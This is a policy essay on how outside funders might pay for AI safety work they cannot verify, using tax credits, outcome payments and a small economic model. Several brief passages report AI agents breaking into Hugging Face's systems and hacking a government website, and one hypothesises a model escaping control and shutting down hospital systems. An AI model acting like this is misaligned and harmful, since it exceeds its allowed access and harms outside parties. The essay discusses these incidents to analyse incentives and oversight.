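# Paying for AI safety work that outsiders cannot verify

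## Why safety work is hard to buy

AI safety work is the research, testing and monitoring meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Most of it happens inside developers, the companies that build advanced AI models. Some outside funders (governments, foundations, insurers, or groups of companies pooling money) want more safety work than developers choose to do, and would pay for it. A funder can check part of what it buys, such as salaries and computing time, but has to take the rest on trust.

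OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made one early promise of large-scale safety work in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making models behave as people intend). Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

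Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said its allocation never came close to the promised 20%. Executives turned down the team's requests for more processors, including routine requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. One of these people said that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

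In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing went to safety research. The company answered that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Its letter added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute, though it also called the new team its chief research bet. The four years that began in July 2023 end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI could still be on schedule. A funder who had paid for the 20% would have had conflicting accounts from anonymous staff and the company, and no agreed figure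 to show a judge.

Even if the team had received all the chips, outsiders could not have told whether it used them well. OpenAI said that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported, while critics of such reorganisations held that only a dedicated team gets resources and a say in decisions. Counting chips does not settle that disagreement. A contract could have fixed the missing number by specifying the chip-hours, the team and the quarter, and by giving an auditor the right to read the logs, but it is much harder to think of a clause that secures good work.

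### Moral hazard, and the difference between seeing and proving

Economists call this difficulty moral hazard. Someone whose effort nobody can verify will supply less of it than the buyer paid for. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the standard model, in which a buyer hires an agent, who picks an action and bears its cost. The buyer never sees the action, only a result that depends partly on luck.

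In one worked example, the agent can idle at no cost, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Idling produces nothing. Moderate effort is equally likely to produce a result worth 1 or a result worth 7, so it averages 4. Hard work produces the better result five times in six and averages 6. After subtracting the cost of effort, hard work is the best choice overall, with a net value of 4 compared with 3 for moderate effort. But a buyer who sees the result worth 1 cannot tell whether the agent worked hard and was unlucky or made only a moderate effort. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the agent does best by idling, because it gets the fee regardless of effort.

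Safety work involves a lot of hidden effort, meaning work whose amount or quality the funder cannot verify. Something is observable if the funder, or a person the funder sends, can find it out. It is verifiable only if that person could then prove it to a third party, such as a court, an auditor or a tax office, so that a payment can depend on it. For example, a visitor who spends a month in a laboratory may become certain that the testers are making no serious effort, but no court would reduce a payment because the visitor is certain.

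The gap has appeared in actual agreements. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its safety work from within, among them Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Apollo's terms. A team of six works inside the company for four months. It may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. So an assessor might believe an engineer who says a particular test was a formality, yet be unable to include that in the report.

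A company can publish a number that outsiders cannot verify. OpenAI has released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, to help the industry agree on how to measure progress. The figures come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

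How much an outsider can prove depends a good deal on the terms of access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use its hardware and office space, and gave them about the same system access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, and it keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits.

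OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak to. A safety researcher said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to talk to more employees.

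According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and when assessors do see private material, the developer has substantial influence over the timing, the scope and what gets published. A funder who wants to make hidden safety work verifiable usually needs the developer's permission first.

### What an auditor can count

| Part of the work | What records can prove | What they leave open |
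|---|---|---|
| Staff | Who is on the payroll, and for how many hours | Whether good people work on the hard problems |
| Computing time | Chip-hours logged to a project | Whether the experiments were worth running |
| Tests | Which tests ran, on which model, and who ran them | How hard the testers looked |
| Findings | That someone filed a report | Whether anyone pursued it, or softened it first |

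The middle column covers substantive information. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, OpenAI listed the outside testers of its o3 model: the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said they had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. Records could confirm or refute every part of that answer.

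Computing time can also be counted. In August 2026 OpenAI said a new system for monitoring its models at work would add about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns against reading this as a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers. The figure is also unrelated to the 2023 pledge. An auditor with access to the logs could measure the extra computing.

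Even when inputs such as spending and chip-hours can be counted, somebody has to decide which of them qualify as safety work. A developer paid for safety spending therefore has a reason to relabel ordinary spending as safety spending. Work that makes a model more reliable may serve both safety and sales, and the chip-hours look the same in the log whichever purpose they served.

Whether safety work succeeds depends on the items in the right-hand column. OpenAI's preparedness team evaluated GPT-4o before its release in 2024, so a checklist would have shown the tests as done. But the team reportedly rushed them to protect the company's lead over competitors, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limits for harmful persuasion. Confirming that tests were run can therefore reveal little about their quality. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* uses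 the episode to argue for a tax credit on safety research.

Outside testers are no easier to judge from the records. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones' account of the investigation, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, one investigator wrote, was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone can audit the time they spent on site, but even the investigators could not fully say whether they had caught what mattered.

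Even a numerical result can depend on the evaluators' judgement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of software tasks and warned that the measurement depended heavily on the evaluators' judgement calls. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. Readers have no way to rule out that METR softened its findings, though none of this implies that it did.

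### Why honest developers still do too little

Moral hazard arises when someone pays for effort and doesn't receive it. Developers would underinvest in safety even without this problem, if they were all completely candid and nobody had paid them.

The first reason is that much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people outside the company that developed it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim had no say in how OpenAI tested or contained them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety, mainly because individual companies pay for it but cannot fully capture the benefits.

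The developer bears some of the harm through lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026. But limited liability caps every penalty at what the developer owns, and this cap matters most for the worst accidents.

Developers do sometimes accept competitive setbacks for safety. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety and security, although this set it back against competitors and it did not know whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. This is some evidence against the most cynical view of the industry. But OpenAI is also describing an incentive problem it faces itself, and there is no reason to expect developers to accept such setbacks to the extent that would be best for everyone.

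The second reason is that others copy what a developer learns. Economists would call part of this a learning spillover, meaning the benefit that one developer's safety work brings to others who adopt its findings. Once published, a better way of detecting deception in a model works for rivals who spent nothing on it. In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI promised to share its results broadly and called helping to make other companies' models safe an important part of the work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings that August for any developer to read. Such sharing is good for the world, but it weakens the commercial reason for doing the work, because a developer that waits can get much of the benefit by reading a paper. How methods spread between developers determines how large this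 effect is and whether sharing can instead strengthen that reason.

An information externality arises when one developer's trials, accidents or reports reveal something valuable to others, who don't pay for it. They learn what can go wrong and can use that knowledge without adopting any technique. The Hugging Face break-in prompted a wave of admissions that AI models had misbehaved in similar ways, including by hacking an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Every developer now knew to look for this kind of failure, but OpenAI got the bad press, and California's attorney general cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents in the suit against the company. A developer that weighs only its own interests will therefore run too few informative trials and be slow to report the results.

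### A small model

A few lines of algebra show how these problems combine. Let *k* be audited spending, such as salaries and chip-hours, and let *e* be hidden effort: the care, judgement and candour that go into using them. Together they produce

social value = *k* + *e* + 0.5*ke*

and they cost the developer

cost = *k*²/2 + *e*²/2.

The last term in the formula for social value makes spending and effort complements. An extra unit of spending adds 1 to social value when effort is zero and 2 when effort is 2, because careful people get more out of the same chips. The squared terms in the cost make each additional unit cost more than the one before.

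The developer captures one fifth of the value, through its reputation, its customers and the accidents it avoids for itself. The other four fifths go to the public and to rivals. Left alone, it chooses *k* and *e* to make

0.2(*k* + *e* + 0.5*ke*) − *k*²/2 − *e*²/2

as large as possible. It adds spending until the next unit brings in no more than it costs. The next unit of spending brings in 0.2(1 + 0.5*e*) and costs *k*, which gives *k* = 0.2 + 0.1*e*. The same step for effort gives *e* = 0.2 + 0.1*k*. The equations mirror each other, so *k* and *e* are equal, 0.9*k* = 0.2, and both come to 0.22.

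Someone choosing for society as a whole would count all of the value, so the conditions become *k* = 1 + 0.5*e* and *e* = 1 + 0.5*k*, which give *k* = *e* = 2.

| | Developer unaided | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Audited spending *k* | 0.22 | 2 |
| Hidden effort *e* | 0.22 | 2 |
| Social value | 0.47 | 6 |
| Cost | 0.05 | 4 |
| Net value | 0.42 | 2 |
| Developer's fifth, minus cost | 0.04 | −2.8 |

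The developer captures a fifth of the value but supplies only a ninth of the best amount of each input, because spending and effort are complements. Too little of either makes the other less worthwhile. Without the 0.5*ke* term, the developer would supply 0.2 of each input, a fifth of the socially best amount of 1.

If a court could verify both inputs, the funder could simply offer about 2.85 for *k* = 2 and *e* = 2, and nothing otherwise. This would cover the developer's loss of 2.8 and the 0.04 it could have made unaided, while everyone else would receive value of 4.8. But the court can verify only *k*, so the funder cannot write that contract.

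These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured what share of the value of its safety work a developer captures, and the results depend on that share. If it were one half, spending and effort without a payment scheme would each rise to 0.67, and net value would rise to 1.11. The model also includes only one developer and leaves out luck. It is useful for comparing payment schemes on the same scale, where a scheme has to raise net value above 0.42 to be an improvement and can raise it to 2 at most.

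A funder that can verify only part of the work has several ways to pay for it. A spending subsidy is a payment or tax credit proportional to the developer's audited spending on safety. An outcome payment is a reward or charge that depends on a measured result, however much the developer spent to achieve it. A developer receives a certification-contingent subsidy only if an inspector finds that it has met a safety standard. The funder can also give grants without result targets to people and institutions whose judgement it trusts.

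## The case for subsidising audited safety spending

A funder can subsidise safety spending without judging whether the work was any good. Governments have run subsidies like this for decades. The United States introduced a tax credit for company research in 1981, and the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax office, already checks companies' claims for researchers' wages, supplies and outside contracts. A safety credit would add one more category to those checks. Paying for results would require a measure of safety that the developer, the funder and a court could all accept, which is much harder to get than spending records.

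The developer also bears little risk, because it receives the credit whether or not the research succeeds. If a funder paid only for successes, developers would tend to avoid exploratory projects, which often fail and cost a lot before they yield anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these upfront costs, together with learning spillovers, probably lead developers to do too little exploratory work. Governments usually address this problem with research grants, but the same reasoning supports a credit.

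Finally, a credit makes safety work cheaper without taxing work that makes models more capable. Legislators who worry about falling behind China can vote for it without slowing any developer down.

### A 25% credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, began pressing Republicans in Congress for an AI safety tax credit in March 2025, hoping to get it into that year's budget bill. Republicans had almost no interest in new rules for the AI industry, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), so a financial incentive seemed more likely to win their support. The law Congress passed in July 2025 did not include the credit, but the proposal is still the most concrete one available.

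Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer could claim a credit for 25% of its qualifying spending in eight areas: security against attackers, alignment, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safes), transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and research on how people and AI work together. The list is broad enough that a developer could claim the full credit for privacy and security work, which business customers demand anyway, without spending anything on severe risks.

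The developer would also have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and keep a public risk framework up to date. This framework sets out how the developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one when Haykel wrote the group's explanation of the proposal, so they would have had to do little more than add any missing elements. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, with technical advice from other agencies, and it would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

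The duty to publish is the only condition that bears on hidden effort. Haykel argues that it gives outsiders a straightforward way to judge whether the credit is paying for meaningful research, and other researchers can often tell a careful paper from a careless one. But their judgment would affect the payment only through minimum standards that the agencies have yet to write. Publication also helps rivals, so the credit adds an incentive only if it is worth more than what the developer loses to them.

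It is unclear how much the credit would be worth. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $40 million of qualifying spending, and takes 25% of that to get $10 million. A tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill, so Matrix would save the full $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as a portion of income that becomes exempt from tax. At the US corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would save only $2.1 million, about 5% of what Matrix spent on safety.

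The original memo describes only a 25% tax credit, so the exemption may be loose wording. If Congress wrote the example into law, though, developers would get about a fifth of the advertised support. A developer that runs at a loss owes no tax, so it would get nothing that year under either version. For such companies, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays it in cash, or letting the developer sell it to a company that owes tax.

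### A baseline that moves

The condition about the previous year's spending is meant to keep the government from paying for work developers would have done anyway, but it can be read in two ways, and both cause problems.

In the Matrix example, the 25% applies to the whole $40 million. This suggests that a developer that spends more than it did last year receives the subsidy on all its spending, not just the increase. If Matrix spent $39.9 million the year before, it receives $10 million for adding $100,000 of work. This rule also penalises uneven budgets. Suppose a developer spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $60 million this year and $50 million next year. It receives $15 million this year and nothing next year. If it instead spends $54 million and then $56 million, it receives $27.5 million for the same total spending. Research spending does not usually grow this evenly, so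 the developer has a reason to delay useful work.

Congress could instead pay only for the increase over last year's spending. Matrix would no longer be paid for old work, but it would also gain little from new work. An extra dollar spent this year would earn 25 cents in credit, but it would also raise next year's baseline by a dollar, cutting next year's credit by 25 cents if the developer's budget keeps rising. The developer would gain only by getting the 25 cents a year early, which is worth about 2 cents at 10% interest. Over ten years of rising budgets, its credits would total a quarter of the difference between its final budget and its budget in the year before the scheme began, however much it spent in between.

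The existing research credit has a milder form of this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes the two versions that companies use. The simplified version pays 14% of a company's spending above half of its average for the previous three years. Each dollar spent raises the baseline for the next three years, which lowers the effective rate to about 8%. The regular version has a stated rate of 20% on spending above a baseline, but the baseline can never be less than half of current spending. Nearly all companies are at that minimum, so their effective rate is 10%.

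The effective rate averages 8.2% across both versions, given that only 65% of contract costs count. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the attempt to reward only additional research has failed, and that a flat credit on all research would target additional research just as well.

A baseline fixed at the developer's spending in the year before the law passed would work better. Every dollar above it would earn the full 25 cents, and spending more this year would not reduce next year's credit. A fixed baseline would favour developers that had neglected safety, since they would start from a low one, and it would become less meaningful as companies grew. Those problems seem smaller than having a credit that gives developers almost no incentive.

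There is fairly encouraging evidence that tax credits increase research spending. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US credit lowers the yearly cost of holding a research investment by 8.6%. Older studies found that research spending rises by about 1% for each 1% fall in that cost, while recent ones found a rise of 2 to 4%. At those rates, the credit would raise research spending by about 9 to 34%, although part of the measured increase may be other spending relabelled as research. The credit is also expensive, with a projected $189 billion in lost revenue over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

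The existing credit gives a company the same support for hiring a researcher whether that person makes the model more powerful or looks for ways it could cause harm. This strengthens the case for a separate safety credit, because only an additional payment for safety research makes it cheaper relative to capability research.

### Which computing costs count

The claim that tax offices can already audit this spending is strongest for salaries. Computing costs are harder to audit, and computing is a large part of what safety teams need.

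Equipment and buildings generally don't qualify for the research credit, so a developer that buys its own chips cannot claim for them. Rented computing can qualify, but only if someone else owns and operates the computer, it is off the company's premises, and the company is not its "primary user". These conditions are meant to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves on paper. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. AI developers usually rent capacity inside a provider's data centre, often for their exclusive use, and it is unclear whether "the computer" is then a chip, a rack or a whole region of the provider's network.

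In Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), the law professor Andrew Leahey sides with OpenAI. He proposes that the tax office should presume a rental is genuine if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the risks of ownership. The tax office could still refuse a claim if, for example, the customer carried the risk of the hardware losing value. This would be an improvement, but it settles only who owns the computer, and an auditor would still have to decide whether the chip-hours went to safety.

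The dispute creates a problem for any safety credit that borrows the existing definitions. A funder that wanted to avoid another quarrel like the one over OpenAI's 20% pledge would ask the developer to reserve a fixed block of computing for its safety team, since that would be the clearest evidence that the team got its chips. But reserving the block makes the developer look like the primary user, and the cost may then not qualify for the credit.

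The tax office also has little experience here. The Tax Adviser notes that the statute and the regulation on rented computers have not changed since they were adopted, and that the IRS audit guide of June 2025 only repeats the statute on this point. Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026) also finds no clear guidance on code written by AI. This gap matters more as developers hand research to AI agents and auditors can learn less from the wage bill about who did the work.

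From the 2026 tax year, most claimants must complete a more detailed section of the research-credit form, according to Crowe's *Onerous R&D Tax Reporting Requirements Delayed*. But the IRS may have fewer people to read the additional detail, because it lost staff in 2025, according to official figures cited in KPMG's *Research credit audits updates and considerations*.

### Tax credits that a developer can lose

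The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose the more ambitious plan in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. Their plan combines a credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and would fund public safety work by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Their central claim is that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

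*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, an earlier version of Eyal and Arbel's article, also included escalating tax penalties for developers that broke safety standards. The published abstract no longer lists these as a separate mechanism, though taking back a benefit is still a kind of penalty. Taking back benefits also makes the scheme less of a pure spending subsidy, because somebody has to decide that a developer was unsafe. That means the funder is again judging results and the developer again bears risk. The penalty is also small compared with the harm a serious accident could do. If Matrix had received one year's credit, the most it could lose this way is $10 million.

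The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. The credit is now 25% of qualifying clinical testing costs, according to the statute's text on PolicyRisk. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, answers the objection that AI developers already have plenty of money by pointing out that drug companies did too, and the credit still changed which projects they chose. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades. A safety credit could similarly tip a research director's decision about where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

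This is a good argument about allocation, but the analogy is weak when effort is hidden. A drug company that tests a medicine carelessly still has to get it past a regulator, and it earns little if the medicine fails. The credit pays for inputs, and the approval process checks the output. The Act also gave successful drugs seven years of market exclusivity, so the credit alone did not produce the approvals. AI safety research has no comparable approval process, so a developer could collect the credit year after year for mediocre work.

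Arbel accepts that the most serious objection is that genuine safety investment is hard to tell from general capability work. The framework's safeguards are audit and attestation, in which someone formally vouches for the work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the earlier version, reports that that version would start with broad categories of verifiable spending and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability work. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, the IRS would use its experience of reviewing research claims, demand detailed documentation and draw on industry benchmarks as they emerge. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI and might need retraining or outside help.

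Arbel also replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be economically irrational, especially given the damage to their reputation if it came out. That is plausible for outright diversion, but a developer can relabel reliability work it was going to do anyway and collect a quarter of the cost without diverting anything. Making the subsidy smaller reduces the gain from abusing it, but a subsidy too small to be worth abusing may not change what a research director does.

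### Subsidies against audits and fines

Tax credits are one way to increase safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models two others, comparing subsidies with audits and fines. In this mathematical model, one company provides a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such errors. They can reduce it by training the language model further on their own data, and the provider can reduce it for all of them by doing more safety training first. The provider negotiates its fee with each agency separately.

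The provider may do too little safety training because its fees return only part of what that training is worth to the agencies. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each one bargains alone. In this model, subsidies raise both safety and profits but require public money. Audits and fines also raise safety without a subsidy, but they reduce profits. Overly strict standards can slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

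It also matters who gets the subsidy. As long as the agencies do some safety training of their own, they cut it by as much as the provider adds. Subsidising the provider then leaves total safety unchanged, while subsidising the agencies increases it. Once the agencies do no safety training, it is better to subsidise the provider. A credit limited to the largest developers could therefore achieve less than it appears to, at least for the everyday errors Tsoy has in mind.

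The model covers only errors of that kind, which become predictably less frequent as training data grows. It excludes catastrophic risks, which are much of the reason governments want to pay for safety. It also assumes perfect enforcement and treats safety investment as a number of training examples, which an auditor could count, so it leaves out hidden effort. Tsoy's results help show who pays under each policy, but not whether the subsidised work would be any good.

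### The subsidy in the small model

The small model does include hidden effort. Suppose the funder refunds a share *c* of what audited spending costs the developer, *k*²/2. The developer now raises spending until

(1 − *c*)*k* = 0.2 + 0.1*e*.

Nobody refunds effort, so the condition for effort stays as it was:

*e* = 0.2 + 0.1*k*.

| Share refunded | Spending *k* | Effort *e* | Net value | Part of the gap closed |
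|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 5.25% (Matrix's exemption) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1% |
| 25% (Matrix's credit) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 4% |
| 82% (the best rate) | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 88% | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| Social optimum | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

At its best, the subsidy closes about a third of the gap between what the developer does unaided and the social optimum. The funder pays 0.69. The value received by the public and the developer's rivals rises from 0.38 to 1.47, so they gain well over that amount even if they fund the whole subsidy. Net value excludes the payment, which only moves money from one party to another, and any cost of raising the taxes.

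Spending should stop at 1.30, short of the socially best 2, because effort is so far below its ideal level. Another unit of spending there is worth 1.16 directly and 0.13 through the extra effort it encourages, which together about equal its cost of 1.30. A funder that refunded 88% would get the ideal amount of spending but only a fifth of the ideal effort, and the result would be worse than at 82%.

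In the small model, the best subsidy rate is far above any credit on offer. The Congressional Research Service puts the best rate for research in general at 14 to 21%, using estimates that research returns two to four times as much to society as to the company that does it. Its calculation applies that ratio only to the return left after subtracting the roughly 17% of its value that research loses each year, so the result stays below 30% however large the spillovers. In the small model, the developer captures only a fifth of the entire value, so a 25% refund is too small. If developers capture more than a fifth, a smaller credit would be enough.

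Effort rises from 0.22 to 0.33 only because spending and effort are complements here. Without the 0.5*ke* term, effort would stay at 0.2 at every refund rate. If spending were a substitute for effort, a higher refund rate would reduce effort.

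## The case for paying on results

An outcome payment depends on how safe a developer's models turn out to be, so the developer gains from anything that makes them safer, including care that no auditor could see. It gains from hiring better testers, giving them enough time and acting on what they find. Nobody has to decide which chip-hours count as safety work, and the developer earns nothing by relabelling ordinary spending.

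### Outcome payments in the small model

In the small model, the best spending subsidy closed only about a third of the gap, because it barely changed hidden effort. Suppose instead that the funder can measure the social value of the work and pays the developer the four fifths that it does not already capture. The developer now receives everything its work is worth and bears all the cost, so it chooses *k* and *e* to make

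(*k* + *e* + 0.5*ke*) − *k*²/2 − *e*²/2

as large as possible. Someone choosing for society as a whole would maximise the same expression, so the developer picks the socially best amounts, *k* = *e* = 2.

Smaller payments also raise spending and effort. If the developer's total share of the value is *a*, including its own fifth and the payment, spending and effort each equal *a*/(1 − 0.5*a*).

| Share of value the funder pays | Spending *k* and effort *e*, each | Net value | Part of the gap closed | Cost to the funder |
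|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.99 | 36% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.57 | 73% | 1.37 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 4.80 |

Paying a quarter of the measured value achieves slightly more than the best spending subsidy and costs the funder less than half as much (0.33 instead of 0.69). The subsidy has to push spending far ahead of effort to achieve its result, while the outcome payment raises both together.

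The full payment of 4.8 is expensive. It equals the entire gain to the public and rivals, and it leaves the developer with a profit of 2, compared with 0.04 unaided. But the funder can recover much of the payment by charging a fee to join the scheme. The developer would accept any fee up to about 1.95, and the fee would not change its choices, because it owes the same amount whatever it does afterwards. Charging the maximum fee reduces the funder's net cost to about 2.85, the same amount it would pay if a court could verify effort.

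Yoo and Giannetti apply the same textbook argument to a user who buys an AI system in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*. The developer can put high or low effort into making the system follow ethical principles. The user sees only the benefits, which also depend on luck. In the contract they propose, the developer keeps the whole measured benefit, π, and pays the user a fixed price, α. The developer then chooses the level of effort that maximizes the average of π minus the cost of effort, which is the level the user would have asked for. If α is the highest price the developer will accept, the user does exactly as well as if it could observe effort.

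Paying on results requires an accurate measure of the work's value, including the harm it prevents to people outside the contract. Developers will try to game any measure that determines their pay.

The developer also has to be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff and values a certain $1 million the same as a 50% chance of $2 million. A risk-averse developer would want extra pay for taking on risk, so the funder would have to choose between strong incentives and paying less. Large companies may be close to risk-neutral about $10 million, but probably not about sums that could bankrupt them.

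Finally, the developer needs enough money to cover a loss. In the worked example from Dütting and colleagues, hard work costs the agent 2 and produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and a result worth 1 otherwise. The buyer could sell the agent the rights to the result for 4, but an unlucky agent would then have paid 4 and worked at a cost of 2 for something worth 1. If the buyer can never take money from the agent, its best option is to pay 3 for the good result and nothing for the bad one. That is just enough to make the agent willing to work hard. The agent keeps 0.5 on average after the cost of the work, and the buyer gets 3.5 instead of 4.

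### Paying on the best evidence of effort

The buyer in that example pays nothing for the result worth 1. Moderate effort produces that result half the time, and hard effort only a sixth of the time, so the result is evidence that the agent did not work hard. A good contract pays for evidence of effort, which can differ from what the buyer values.

The economist Bengt Holmström put this in general form in 1979, in what economists now call the informativeness principle. Suppose a contract already depends on a result *x*, and the buyer could also observe a signal *y*. The buyer should use *y* if it carries information about effort that *x* does not. It should ignore *y* if, once *x* is known, the chance of each value of *y* is the same at every level of effort:

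P(*y* | *x*, *e*) = P(*y* | *x*).

In that case *y* would only add luck to the developer's pay. The principle matters only when the developer is risk-averse or short of money. Otherwise, paying the developer the full value already gives the ideal result, so further signals cannot improve it.

A developer's contract should therefore include some signals that have nothing to do with its own conduct. If attackers exploit a flaw in shared software to break into every developer, each break-in is weak evidence of how careful that developer was. A funder should penalize a developer less for such a break-in than for one that no other developer suffered. The contract can also include a close call that harmed nobody.

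The charge for a disaster may not need to depend on its size. Suppose a developer's care affects the chance that a model escapes its control, but not how many hospital systems the model then shuts down. The number of hospital systems then adds no information about the developer's care. A flat charge equal to the average harm from an escape would give the developer the same incentive as a charge for the actual harm, and the developer would more likely be able to pay it.

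### When the result is a rare disaster

Paying on results is difficult because the accidents that funders worry about most are rare. Suppose $10 million of hidden effort cuts the chance of a serious accident this year from 2% to 1%.

A funder could offer a bonus for a year without an accident. If safety work costs a developer $10 million and raises its chance of collecting the bonus from 98% to 99%, the bonus has to be $1 billion for the increased chance to cover that cost. On average, the funder would then pay a careful developer $990 million for $10 million of work, and a careless developer $980 million.

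Charging the developer $1 billion after an accident gives it the same incentive at almost no cost to the funder. A careful developer pays $10 million a year on average and a careless one $20 million, so the saving covers the effort. The funder could also combine the bonus with an upfront fee of $980 million, but that is much the same as a charge, since the developer loses the fee if there is an accident.

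An accident is also much better evidence than its absence, so a safety record is a poor basis for rewards. An accident is twice as likely if the developer has been careless. But the probability of a year without one is 99% if the developer has been careful and 98% if not, so the funder learns almost nothing from such a year. A funder who started out thinking that the developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would need about 68 accident-free years to think careful was twice as likely.

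The charge works only if the developer can pay it. If the developer can lose at most $400 million, the effort saves it just $4 million a year on average, which is less than the $10 million it costs, so the developer won't make it. A higher charge would not change this. Nor would a worse accident: if the harm were $100 billion, the effort would be worth $1 billion a year to society, but this developer still wouldn't spend $10 million on it. In general, the amount the developer can lose has to be at least the cost of the effort divided by the reduction in risk. If the same $10 million cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, the developer would need to have $10 billion to lose.

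One way round this is to charge for something more common than the accident. Suppose close calls happen ten times as often as accidents, and the same effort cuts their probability from 20% to 10%. A charge of $100 million for each close call then makes the effort worthwhile, and a developer with $400 million can pay that. In a related proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that courts could award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe too large to insure. This approach seems to me the most promising fix for limited liability, except that it gives developers a strong reason to hide close calls.

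### Prizes and bounties

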